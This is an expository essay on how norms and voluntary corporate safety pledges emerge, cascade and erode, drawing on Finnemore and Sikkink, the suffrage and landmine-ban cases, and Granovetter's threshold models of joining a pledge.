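# Norm cascades and norm erosion: how corporate norms and voluntary safety pledges emerge, spread and weaken

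## What a norm is and how a pledge differs from one

In a norm cascade, a shared standard of conduct spreads quickly because each new adopter gives the rest a further reason to adopt it. In norm erosion, the standard loses its force as breaches become common and people eventually stop calling them breaches. Scholars of international politics developed the idea of norm cascades in the 1990s to explain how governments came to give women the vote or to renounce certain weapons, and they took the word "cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Companies show similar patterns. They publicly promise to stop using a chemical, to lend less to polluters, or to test an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and some of them later rewrite or drop the promise. A company can make such a promise without a norm behind it.

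The usual definition of a norm comes from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), who describe it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". An identity here is a role, such as being a state, a surgeon or a bank. The most important word is "appropriate", because a norm has what they call "oughtness": members of the group think that an actor of this kind ought to behave in this way, and they disapprove of one that does not. A norm need not be good, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery rested on norms too, since slaveholders and many others thought it proper. The definition also does not fix how many people must share the judgment. A norm may be strong or weak, and it may hold in only one region or industry.

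### Habits, technical standards, contracts and laws

A common practice without an "ought" is a habit. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, gives the example of American adults drinking coffee in the morning. Everyone expects it, but nobody reproaches an adult who doesn't. Many common business practices are also habits. If most software firms release their big update in the autumn, a firm that waits until spring surprises people but doesn't offend them.

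Technical standards are harder to classify. The shape of a plug or the format of a file mostly works as what philosophers call a convention, a solution to a coordination problem. Each manufacturer wants to use the same shape as the others, and would have used a different one if they had. David Lewis, who gave the classic account of conventions in 1969, thought that every convention is also a norm, because people react badly to anyone who departs from it. Southwood and Eriksson (2011) disagree in *Norms and Conventions*. They argue that a convention exists only while people generally follow it and want to follow it as long as others do. A norm depends on neither, so members of a group may often break it, and want to break it, while still accepting that they should not. On that view, a manufacturer that makes an odd-shaped plug has made a commercial mistake but wronged nobody. Making a plug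 that causes house fires is wrong, so a standard that rules out such plugs contains a norm, however technical it is.

A contract creates a duty to named parties, usually in return for something, and a court can enforce it. If a supplier delivers late, paying the penalty in the contract often settles the matter. When a firm breaks a norm, people who never had a contract with it disapprove, and there is no agreed penalty it can pay to settle the matter.

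Law overlaps with norms more than any of these. Max Weber, whom Jurkovich discusses, distinguished the two by who enforces them. A law has a staff whose job is to secure obedience, while a norm (he called it a convention) relies on general disapproval. A law can also exist without anyone approving of it or even knowing about it. American law forbids streaming films without paying for them, but Jurkovich recalls that nobody in her college dormitory thought worse of the students who did it. She also points out that nearly all states have ratified at least one binding agreement that makes governments responsible for their people's right to food, yet other governments do not shame Britain at United Nations meetings over the four million or more Britons without secure access to food. She infers that the legal duty has not produced a norm, even among the states that agreed to it.

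The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and also expect others to think that they ought to. On this account, a private conviction is not a norm, however many people hold it. The entry reports a survey in which all the landlords were willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Executives could easily be in the same position, each convinced that the industry should give up some practice but sure that the others see no harm in it.

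### Jurkovich's stricter test

Jurkovich thinks that scholars have come to use the word "norm" too loosely. She says a norm must contain a moral "ought", a defined actor, and a specific behaviour expected of that actor. Members of some society must share the norm, and it must be precise enough for them to tell who has broken it. "Good governments ought to regulate elections to ensure they are free and fair" meets her definition. She calls "Elections ought to be regulated" a moral principle instead, because it leaves open who should regulate them.

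Shaming is difficult when a principle doesn't specify who should act. Jurkovich cites the human rights campaigner Kenneth Roth, who wrote that shaming works only when it is clear what the violation is, who committed it and what would remedy it. She considers sustainable development a moral principle with many supporters but nobody in particular to blame. Corporate statements often leave out the actor too. A critic can't hold any one company to "AI should benefit everyone", but can hold a company to "A company that trains a powerful AI model ought to test it for help with building weapons before releasing it" if enough people agree with it.

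The "ought" must also be an obligation. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if people earn praise for doing it but no blame for not doing it, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his squad. Giving to charity is a smaller example, and much of what companies call their responsibility to society is probably supererogatory too.

Under this test, a standard that is still forming, where people agree roughly but dispute the details, is not a norm. Jurkovich accepts this exclusion, arguing that many attempts to create norms fail and that a word covering both failures and successes is of little use for building theories. This strictness seems useful for studying firms, because companies publish so many statements of principle that, under a looser test, norms would appear to be everywhere.

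### Excuses and blame as evidence

Because an "ought" cannot be observed directly, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the talk that norms prompt, especially justifications. Treating the number of actors who follow a standard as proof of a norm would be circular, because scholars want to use norms to explain that behaviour.

Their example is how the United States justified keeping its land mines in Korea. In September 1997, negotiators in Oslo had just finished drafting a treaty against antipersonnel mines, now known as the Ottawa Convention, and the United States declined to sign it. President Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that American and South Korean troops faced an army of one million, only 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came. He added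 that the mines lay in a zone with no villages or civilians, and so were not causing the problem that everyone was trying to solve. When a reporter asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, he denied being in their company and listed the mines that his government had already destroyed.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without an emerging norm against mines, the United States would not have needed to justify its mines in Korea. That inference is a little too quick, because a president who has just turned down a treaty will explain himself anyway, and the military argument would have been enough. The remark about civilians is better evidence of a norm, since it helps only with listeners who think it wrong to lay mines that kill civilians. Taken alone, it would be evidence only of a narrower norm than the treaty's. But Clinton also set dates for replacing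 antipersonnel mines altogether, 2003 in most places and 2006 in Korea, and a government that saw nothing wrong with the weapon would hardly have done so.

Twenty-eight years later, the excuse had changed. In a December 2025 memorandum, the Department of War (2025), formerly the US Department of Defense, removed all geographic limits on the use of mines, so Korea no longer needed an exception. The department defends mines first on military grounds, saying they protect troops from being outflanked and delay attackers or steer them into traps, all with fewer soldiers. It also promises to limit harm to civilians and requires mines to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Those restraints still reflect the narrower norm, but there is little sign of the broader one.

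Jurkovich has less faith in justifications. People explain generous acts in the same words as dutiful ones ("it was the right thing to do"), so a researcher who counts such phrases will mistake generosity for obligation. She relies instead on the reaction to a breach, which she considers both necessary and sufficient to show that a norm exists. Her objection is strongest against the reasons people give for doing something. Excuses for not doing it are better evidence, because people seldom feel the need to excuse themselves for omitting a favour. Blame is better evidence still, because it shows what others think rather than what the speaker expects them to think. Human Rights Watch (2014) condemned the Korean exception as no more acceptable than it had been in 1997, when America's allies strongly rebuffed the request for one. Amnesty International called the decision of 2025 devastating.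 Campaigning organisations assign blame routinely, so the rebuff from allied governments is probably stronger evidence of a norm.

Calling such a reaction "necessary" also looks too strong, because there is no reaction to observe if nobody has broken the norm or nobody has found out. When everyone complies, silence may even be a sign that the norm is strong. Finnemore and Sikkink note that people can take a norm so much for granted that following it provokes no response. Silence about a known breach, however, suggests that the norm is weak. Attempts to evade a norm can also reveal that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of the Ik people, whose starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. An observer would have seen no sharing, but the trouble the hunters took is hard to explain unless they recognised a duty to share.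 A company that moves a disputed practice into a subsidiary with a different name may also be evading a norm it recognises.

### Adoption, compliance and acceptance

A pledge is a firm's public statement, which no law requires, that it will or will not do something. Unlike a norm, which a group shares, a pledge belongs to the firm that made it. A firm may pledge something that nobody expects of it, and a norm may apply to firms that have pledged nothing. Breaking any pledge violates the norm of keeping one's word, so critics who blame a firm for doing so may object to the conduct itself or only to the broken promise. One way to tell is to check whether they also blame a firm that does the same thing but never made the pledge. If they do, they hold a norm about the conduct.

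Even the norm of keeping one's word can be weak. In April 2017 the United Nations announced that 41 donors, most of them states, had pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. Jurkovich writes that donors often fail to deliver what they pledge, and she doubts that other states penalize them socially for it.

*Adoption* means that a firm signs a pledge. *Compliance* means that it does what the pledge describes, whether or not it has signed. *Acceptance* means that the firm and others treat a breach as wrong. Southwood and Eriksson draw here on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of a "reflective critical attitude". Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also criticise a player who moves it wrongly, and they admit that the criticism is fair when they have done it themselves.

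Adopting a pledge, complying with it and believing in the norm behind it are separate things. Suppose that makers of household paint draw up a pledge to stop using a certain solvent. Harrow, an invented firm, signs but goes on using the solvent. This is adoption without compliance, which sociologists call decoupling if the gap lasts. Lindqvist, also invented, never signs, but it switched to water-based paint years ago because water is cheap. It complies without having adopted the pledge, and perhaps without holding any view about what paint makers ought to do.

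Suppose two paint makers, Marlow and Tessier, sign a pledge to avoid a solvent. Marlow runs short of the substitute and ships a month's paint with the solvent in it, then apologises and takes the cans back. Tessier ships the same paint but announces that the pledge was a mistake, because the solvent is harmless and no paint maker should have to avoid it. Testing that month's paint would show no difference between the firms, but only Marlow has conceded that its critics are right. Even if Marlow is insincere, by apologising it publicly acknowledges that it did something wrong. The effect of Tessier's statement on the norm depends on how others respond. If rival makers, shops and customers condemn it, most of the group still accepts the standard. If they shrug or say they had been thinking the same, the standard had less support than the list of signatories suggested.

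American policy on mines is a real, though partial, case of compliance without adoption. In *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014), the Obama White House said it would follow the key requirements of the Ottawa Convention everywhere outside the Korean Peninsula, but it did not join the treaty. The Trump White House cancelled that policy in 2020, saying that it could put American forces at a severe disadvantage. The Biden administration returned to it in June 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022) records, and the memorandum of 2025 ended it again. Because the United States had never joined the treaty, each administration could reverse the previous one's policy by announcement. The two campaigning organisations blamed a government that had never signed, so the norm they were defending was about mines and not only about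 keeping promises.

### Unilateral, joint and conditional pledges

A *unilateral* pledge is one firm's promise in its own words. The firm can rewrite it without asking anyone, and outsiders find it hard to compare with rivals' promises, which are worded differently. In a *joint* pledge, several firms sign a single text, so each can hold the others to it and critics can judge them all by the same rule. A *conditional* pledge applies only if something else is true, such as the main competitors doing the same. Either a unilateral or a joint pledge can be conditional. Clinton made both a unilateral promise and a conditional one in the same speech. He listed steps that the United States would take on its own, and he offered to sign a treaty if it allowed time to phase out existing mines and let American forces keep their antitank mines.

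Conditions in a pledge change what counts as a breach. A firm that promised to hold back a product for as long as its rivals did can release it once they release theirs without breaking its word, though people who forget the condition will accuse it of doing so. If the condition is vague, the firm can decide for itself when the promise has lapsed. A pledge with no written condition may still have one in practice. If Bicchieri is right that people's willingness to follow a norm usually depends on what they expect of others, managers who signed an unconditional pledge may waver when they see competitors leave.

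### From states to firms

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms for states, and they mention campaigns aimed at companies only in a footnote, on the activists who pressed McDonald's to give up its clamshell sandwich boxes. Their theory has three stages, emergence, cascade and internalization, and applying it to firms needs care. A paint maker that gives up a cheap solvent can lose its customers within a season, whereas a state that gives up land mines does not lose its citizens to a neighbour that keeps them. Firms also disappear more often than states. A firm can go bankrupt, or a competitor can buy it and discard its pledges, so the group that holds a norm can lose a member without anyone changing their mind. Managers answer to owners, who may regard a costly promise as a waste of their money, and to courts and regulators in a way that governments mostly do not. The law may penalise a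 firm for advertising a promise it does not keep, but it may also forbid competitors to agree to hold back a product. These differences do not show that the theory fails for firms. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that legal scholars had found the same processes of persuasion, imitation and cascade within a single country, under a state able to enforce its laws, and they mention the end of duelling among gentlemen in the American South as one case.

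## The three stages of the norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink wanted to explain how a demand that most governments once ignored, such as votes for women, comes to seem obvious to nearly all of them. They argue that governments adopt a norm for different reasons as it spreads. The first do so because campaigners persuade them. Later ones do so largely because others already have, and eventually people follow the norm without thinking. Finnemore and Sikkink drew this pattern from existing studies of particular norms, mainly women's suffrage and the laws of war, rather than from a general theory of behaviour.

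| Stage | Who spreads the norm | Main motives | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Governments that have already adopted it, international bodies, campaign networks | Among new adopters: legitimation, conformity, esteem | Socialization, through praise, criticism and incentives |
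| Internalization | Professions, lawyers, officials | Little conscious motive, because the norm seems obvious | Training, law, habit |

### Emergence

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that works to persuade others to accept a new norm. One example is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to bring about the first Geneva Convention, which protects the wounded and those who treat them. Commanders at the time regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Suffrage campaigners likewise had to persuade women themselves, most of whom did not at first think they needed the vote.

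A new norm has to compete with norms that people already hold, and campaigners sometimes break the old ones on purpose. Suffragettes chained themselves to fences, smashed the windows of government buildings, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain such people without empathy, altruism or sincere belief in an idea. In their account, campaigners also calculate carefully and choose tactics that work, but their aim is to change what other people want. Finnemore and Sikkink call this "strategic social construction", as part of their argument against treating norms and rational calculation as rival explanations.

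Campaigners also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others work inside an organisation that has other business, whose staff may filter the message. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about relieving poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. An organisation that lends money can pressure poorer governments, whereas a network of charities facing a powerful government has to persuade it, mostly by getting information to officials and the press.

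Before a norm reaches the tipping point, governments have usually written it into a treaty or the rules of an international body. A written rule clarifies what counts as a breach and how to respond to one. After the Gulf War, for instance, the existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped governments coordinate sanctions and inspections in Iraq. But women's suffrage began to cascade without such a rule, so Finnemore and Sikkink do not treat this step as necessary.

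### Cascade

The tipping point is the level of adoption beyond which each new adoption makes others more likely. Governments rarely adopt a norm before this point without a strong domestic movement, but afterwards they adopt it faster and often without such a movement. Some scholars call this contagion, but Finnemore and Sikkink find that word too passive. They prefer "socialization" because governments that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and criticise those that don't, sometimes adding sanctions or incentives. Campaigners also keep working. After the first Geneva Convention was adopted, the Red Cross helped governments teach the new rules to their soldiers, and collected and publicised reports of violations.

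A government may accept a norm because other countries treat it as an outlaw. It loses trust abroad, and this may also weaken its authority at home, since citizens judge their rulers partly by what other countries say about them. Finnemore and Sikkink call this motive legitimation and think it helps explain the regime changes in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe. Another motive is conformity, the wish to show that one belongs to the group. A third, esteem, is more personal, because leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves.

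The evidence for conformity and esteem comes mainly from psychology. In some experiments, people make plainly false statements to avoid disagreeing with a group. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalising from individuals to states is difficult, but they point out that campaigners often criticise individual leaders, and that some leaders have changed policy to improve their image on human rights. In practice the three motives are hard to tell apart, because a president might sign the same popular treaty to win his voters' respect, to fit in with neighbouring states or to think well of himself.

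### Internalization

At the end of a successful cascade, people take the norm for granted. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Professional training contributes to this by teaching people what to value as well as what to know. When members of a profession staff ministries and international bodies, policy comes to reflect their norms. During the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and fill them with like-minded ecologists. Habit also contributes, but more slowly. Officials who cooperate on technical tasks for years may come to trust one another, and their sense of what is proper can shift without anyone arguing for it.

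Finnemore and Sikkink give an example from their own field. *International Organization*, the journal that published their article, ran only one piece on gender or women in its first fifty years. They suspect that scholars did not think of this as a subject for the journal and so did not write about it; they do not accuse the editors of rejecting such work. Internalization is the hardest stage to study, and the easiest to assert without proof, because a norm this settled leaves almost no trace.

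### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is the case with the best figures. Finnemore and Sikkink date the norm's emergence to the 1848 women's rights meeting at Seneca Falls, New York, and count twenty states that had given women the vote by 1930. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The rate of adoption rose about tenfold, from one state every four years before the tipping point to more than two a year after it. Part of this increase reflects the choice of starting date, because the first decades of campaigning produced no adoptions. If the count starts in 1890, shortly before the first countries acted, the increase is about fivefold.

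The number of states was also growing. Twenty adopters were about a third of the states that existed in 1930, so there were roughly sixty in all, yet some sixty-eight had adopted women's suffrage by 1950. Some of the late adopters must have been new states, which wrote their first constitutions when votes for women were already normal elsewhere. This fits the idea that the norm had become part of what it meant to be a state, but it is weaker evidence that pressure converted resistant governments.

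The evidence for a change in causes is more convincing than the evidence for a change in pace. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), a statistical study of 133 countries between 1890 and 1990, found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from a suffrage organisation at home. Afterwards, countries did so without any such pressure. Over the century, national politics became less influential and international links more so. The strongest powers did not impose the norm, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States.

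Still, a government can have domestic reasons for a reform even if nobody is demonstrating for it. The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that where women gained the vote gradually, as they did in the largest group of cases, the outcome depended on electoral calculation. Politicians who faced real competition supported the reform if they expected women to vote for their party. The suffrage movement gave them information and a possible means of mobilising the new voters, and Teele considers both the activism and the electoral incentive necessary. Her account is compatible with the life cycle for the years before 1930, though it adds a motive that has little to do with persuasion. If it also holds for later years, it is a rival explanation, because a party leader in the 1940s might have extended the vote to win the next election,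 with very little concern for his country's reputation.

Finnemore and Sikkink say in one passage that the suffrage cascade lasted twenty years. In another, they say it lasted forty and suggest that norms now spread faster than they used to. They compare suffrage with the norm against violence against women, which they say went from emergence to cascade in under twenty years. Their argument holds with either figure, because it rests mostly on the eighty years that suffrage took to emerge, but two norms are weak evidence of acceleration.

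### The campaign against land mines

The ban on antipersonnel mines progressed even faster. Six humanitarian organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, according to *Are landmines illegal*, by the demining organisation FSD. In sessions between September 1995 and May 1996, governments discussed mines at a review of the United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Only four states there backed wording that called for a comprehensive ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. The negotiators agreed to eventually ban mines that cannot destroy or deactivate themselves, but placed almost no restrictions on other mines.

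Canada then took the question elsewhere. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by challenging governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. He later admitted that he had been unsure of the result, and the campaigners were unsure too. In a speech at the signing conference, published in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Ottawa Landmines Convention* (1997), campaign coordinator Jody Williams recalled that she and a few others had bet over dinner after the challenge on how many governments would sign. She guessed 36, and the highest guess was about 75.

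The campaign against antipersonnel mines was unusual because private organisations were telling governments what their military interests were. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) treats it as a hard case for that reason, since security scholars had usually assumed that states worked out such interests for themselves. The campaigners made heavy use of pictures of injured people. Established organisations also joined in. In 1995 the United Nations refugee agency announced a boycott of companies that made or sold the mines, and it has since required the companies it deals with to declare that they do neither.

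Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a landmine ban by May 1997. They mistakenly add that 124 states ratified the treaty that December. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, an entry in a Dutch treaty database, lists 121 parties that signed on 3 and 4 December 1997. Kenya signed on the 5th and Zambia on the 12th, which brought the total to 123 by the end of the year, but only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified the treaty that month. *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives 122 signatures, and Disarmament Diplomacy lists 123 because it includes Kenya and Zambia.

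A government that signs a treaty announces that it intends to join, but ratification, which usually needs a vote in parliament, is what binds it. The mine treaty required forty ratifications to take effect. The fortieth came in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. Poland, which had signed in December 1997, did not ratify until 2012, and the Marshall Islands took until 2025. The cascade in December 1997 was therefore one of signatures, and the legal commitments followed over months and years.

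The cascade may also have begun earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink place it. If four states backed a complete ban in the spring of 1996 and sixty did a year later, support was already growing very fast before it reached a third of states. The figures are not strictly comparable, since backing a clause in a negotiation is a greater commitment than declaring support for a goal. The later jump to 121 happened partly because the treaty did not open for signature until 3 December, so governments that had decided in September had to wait.

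Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, concludes that the cascades behind the mine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions both started earlier than the literature supposes. In her account, campaigners used praise to encourage the early joiners, who wanted to be leaders and were not imitating their peers or giving in to shaming. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, showed the kind of ambition she describes when he told the mine treaty's signing conference that his country was the first in the world to ratify.

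### Why norms tip

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict when or where it would happen. They tentatively suggest that tipping rarely occurs before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more than others. A critical state (or, among firms, a critical actor) is one whose failure to adopt the norm would defeat or at least compromise the norm's purpose.

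Finnemore and Sikkink's cases for the one-third figure are suffrage in 1930 and land mines in May 1997. These cases may show less than they seem to, because any norm that nearly every state eventually adopts must at some point have been adopted by a third of states. If adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, a third is roughly where the curve begins to look steep, whatever the cause. Testing the claim would require counting the norms that reached a third and then stalled, and the norms that took off sooner, but they count neither.

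The figure also depends on what counts as adoption. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force may be a useful sign that a norm has reached critical mass. By that measure, the mine ban reached critical mass in March 1999, fifteen months after more than 120 governments signed the treaty. Formal models of tipping, in which each actor joins once enough others have, supply part of the missing explanation.

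France and Britain were critical states because they produced mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think the two countries' decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 could well have contributed to the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical in this sense, but a state can also be critical because of its moral standing. South Africa under Nelson Mandela, for example, influenced other governments, especially in Africa.

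By the same criterion, the United States, Russia and China look critical too, since a ban that leaves out three major military powers is compromised. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that all three came to Ottawa only as observers. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. This keeps their hypothesis consistent with the landmine case, but the hypothesis then predicts little because they do not say how many critical states are enough.

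The treaty achieved a good deal without the three powers. UNODA credits it with virtually halting world production of antipersonnel mines and says that more than 40 million stockpiled mines are gone. Petrova goes further, arguing that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it. One reason may be that their absence leaves the leading role to smaller states that want it.

### Which norms succeed

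Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses from the literature about what helps a norm spread, and leave them for others to test. One is that a government insecure about its standing, at home or abroad, should be keener to adopt norms that others admire. They cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan, unsure of its position as an international leader, was more open than Germany to international norms about refugees. Another is that a norm spreads more easily when its promoters are prominent, meaning that others regard them as successful and want to resemble them. Almost all the early leaders on women's suffrage, for example, were Western. Prominence need not mean military power, since conquerors of Greece and of China adopted norms from the people they had defeated.

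Wording matters too, and clear, specific norms probably do better than vague ones, which agrees with Jurkovich's point about shaming. A norm's content may matter more. Margaret Keck and Sikkink proposed that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they demand legal equality of opportunity. A ban on landmines fits the first description, and suffrage fits the second.

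This hypothesis explains why temperance never reached a tipping point, even though many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol. Norms against drinking and smoking suddenly grew stronger much later, when the public learned about harm to unborn children and to bystanders.

In earlier work that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, Richard Price doubts that a norm's content explains much of its success. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they had been prohibited in this way. He gives more weight to their association with poison, which was already forbidden, and on this view a new norm succeeds because it fits an existing one.

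Campaigners can create that fit by their choice of words. Opponents of female circumcision, as it was then called, won little support because many societies value male circumcision. They gained many more supporters once they called the practice female genital mutilation and presented it as violence against women. The example counts against a simple version of the content hypothesis, since the bodily harm was the same under both names.

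Upheaval can also help a new norm. A war or a depression discredits the ideas of those who lost or failed, and people start looking for new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink reason that the end of the Cold War should have been such a time. The mine campaign, which began in 1992, fits their reasoning, but so does any other campaign that prospered in that decade.

### Objections to the model

Finnemore and Sikkink built their theory on suffrage, the Geneva Conventions and the mine ban, which all succeeded. Successful cases can illustrate how norms spread, but they cannot establish that failed norms lacked the same features. Finnemore and Sikkink do not expect every norm to succeed, and they say that many new norms never reach a tipping point and that completing the life cycle is not inevitable. However, this does not help anyone estimate a new norm's chances. Temperance is the only failed campaign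 they use for comparison, and later scholars have looked for others. Jennifer Bailey (2008) studied the campaign against commercial whaling as a case of failed norm change because it won an international moratorium but did not convince the leading whaling nations that whaling was wrong.

The model can also become circular. If the only sign of a tipping point is the rush of adoptions after it, saying that the tipping point caused the rush explains nothing. The same applies to critical states if scholars identify them afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink's best defence is their claim that the causes of adoption change along with its pace, because that claim can be tested. It would have counted against the model if suffrage had spread quickly after 1930 but only where national movements were strong, and Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan found the opposite. The evidence on land mines is less favourable.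 If Petrova is right, governments that joined early were already seeking esteem, before the stage to which the model assigns that motive.

The model is also limited because its stages run in one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for norms that stall, and they note that a newer norm may have to compete with an established one, but they do not describe how a norm loses its force after a cascade. The model has no stage for withdrawals such as those of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which have all left the mine treaty since December 2025.

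Other critics say that norms change as they spread. Antje Wiener has argued since 2004 that people who accept the same norm often understand it differently, and that they settle its meaning for a time by using it and arguing over it. In *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms* (2012), a study of gender equality at the United Nations, Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True treat norms as processes. They think vagueness can help a norm spread because different groups can give it their own meaning. If they are right, a campaign that insists on clarity may lose supporters.

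Even the mine treaty, which is about as clear as treaties get, left room for interpretation. Verdragenbank reproduces the declarations that some governments attached to it. Canada declared on the day it signed that its soldiers would not break the treaty merely by taking part in joint operations with an army that uses mines. Australia, the Czech Republic and Poland later said much the same. Australia added that benefiting indirectly from mines laid by others did not count as "use". All four accepted the ban but read it more narrowly than many campaigners would have.

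Finnemore and Sikkink would probably not dispute this. They write that domestic institutions and norms filter international norms, so interpretation and compliance vary by country. They also warn that scholars often treat sovereignty, for example, as a single norm when it is a collection of norms that has changed over time. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018) take up a similar idea in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*. They compare the norm of nuclear disarmament, which belongs to a larger regime, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which does not, and suggest that a surrounding structure can help norms last when people challenge one of them. The life cycle model leaves out this kind of support because it follows one norm at a time.

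Amitav Acharya objects that the model gives all the initiative to those who export a norm. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), he studied governments in Southeast Asia and found that local leaders reshape foreign ideas to fit their existing beliefs, which he calls localization, and reject ideas they cannot reshape. His objection fits some of Finnemore and Sikkink's wording, since they write of inducing norm breakers to become norm followers. But they also describe campaigners who use an international norm to win an argument in their own country, so their model does give local actors some initiative.

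The main disagreement is about what happens after a norm is established internationally. Finnemore and Sikkink hold that domestic influences then weaken considerably, whereas Acharya holds that local leaders continue to decide what the norm will mean in their country. The suffrage study supports Finnemore and Sikkink on whether and when a state adopts a norm. But a count of adoptions cannot show how each government then interpreted the norm, which is what Acharya studied.

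## Tipping points in joining and leaving a pledge

Sociologists had a model of tipping two decades before Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about norms. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options where the advantages and disadvantages of each depend on how many other people choose it. His main example is a riot. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd, so many people who would never start a riot will join a large one. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins.

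The same idea applies to a pledge. A firm's *joining threshold* is the number of other firms that must be in the pledge before it will sign. A firm with a threshold of zero signs alone, perhaps because its managers believe in the cause or because it has already stopped doing what the pledge forbids. A firm with a high threshold may fear losing customers to rivals that stay out. The threshold reflects the combined effect of such reasons, so they can't be inferred from it, and Granovetter stresses that it does not measure what anyone thinks is right. He cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not approve of stealing or even particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status if they had refused once others had started. For much the same reason, managers may sign a pledge they consider pointless.

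### Ten firms decide whether to join

Suppose an industry has ten firms, with joining thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first firm signs by itself. The second needs one other member, so it signs next, then the third, which needs two, and so on until all ten have joined. If only the second firm's joining threshold were changed, from 1 to 2, the first firm would still sign but no other firm would, because each of the other nine would be waiting for at least two members.

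| Firms already in the pledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms willing to be in, first industry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 10 | 10 |
| Firms willing to be in, second industry | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | 10 | 10 |

Membership grows while willing firms outnumber members, and it stops when the two are equal. Granovetter writes this equilibrium as r = F(r), where r is the share of the group that has joined and F(r) is the share whose joining threshold is r or lower. For example, if 60% of a crowd is rioting now, the rioters a moment later will be everyone whose threshold is 60% or lower.

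The two numbers match only at ten members in the first industry, but at both one and ten in the second, so the second industry's firms could settle at either level. Its tipping point is two members, so if a campaigner persuades any one of the nine waiting firms to sign early, the rest will follow. Thomas Schelling, whose work on segregated neighbourhoods gave Granovetter the idea, also found that a group can have several equilibria. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes this as his primary finding.

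The average joining threshold is 4.5 in the first industry and 4.6 in the second, a difference that a survey of managers would hardly detect. A journalist who saw only the results would probably describe one industry as responsible and the other as indifferent. According to Macy and Evtushenko, Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. In another of his examples, each of 100 people will riot once enough others have, and their thresholds are normally distributed around an average of 25. When the spread is small, at most about six people riot. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest.

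Chance also affects how many people join. Granovetter imagines a city where 1% of people would riot alone, 1% would riot once 1% of the crowd had, and so on up to 99%. Everyone in a crowd of 100 with exactly this mix would riot. But if the 100 people are drawn at random from the city, there is a 37% chance that none of them is willing to start, and about a 50% chance that the crowd ends with one rioter or none. By the same reasoning, two industries whose managers hold the same range of views could end up with very different pledges.

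### Ten firms decide whether to stay

Schelling had studied exit by asking how many white neighbours had to leave a district before a given white resident left too. Residents who needed the least prompting left first, as The New Republic's *Situationism* explains, and their departure prompted others. Granovetter mentions such a "reverse bandwagon", but in his basic model nobody who has joined can leave. A model of exits from a pledge also needs a *staying threshold* for each firm, the number of other firms that must remain for it to stay.

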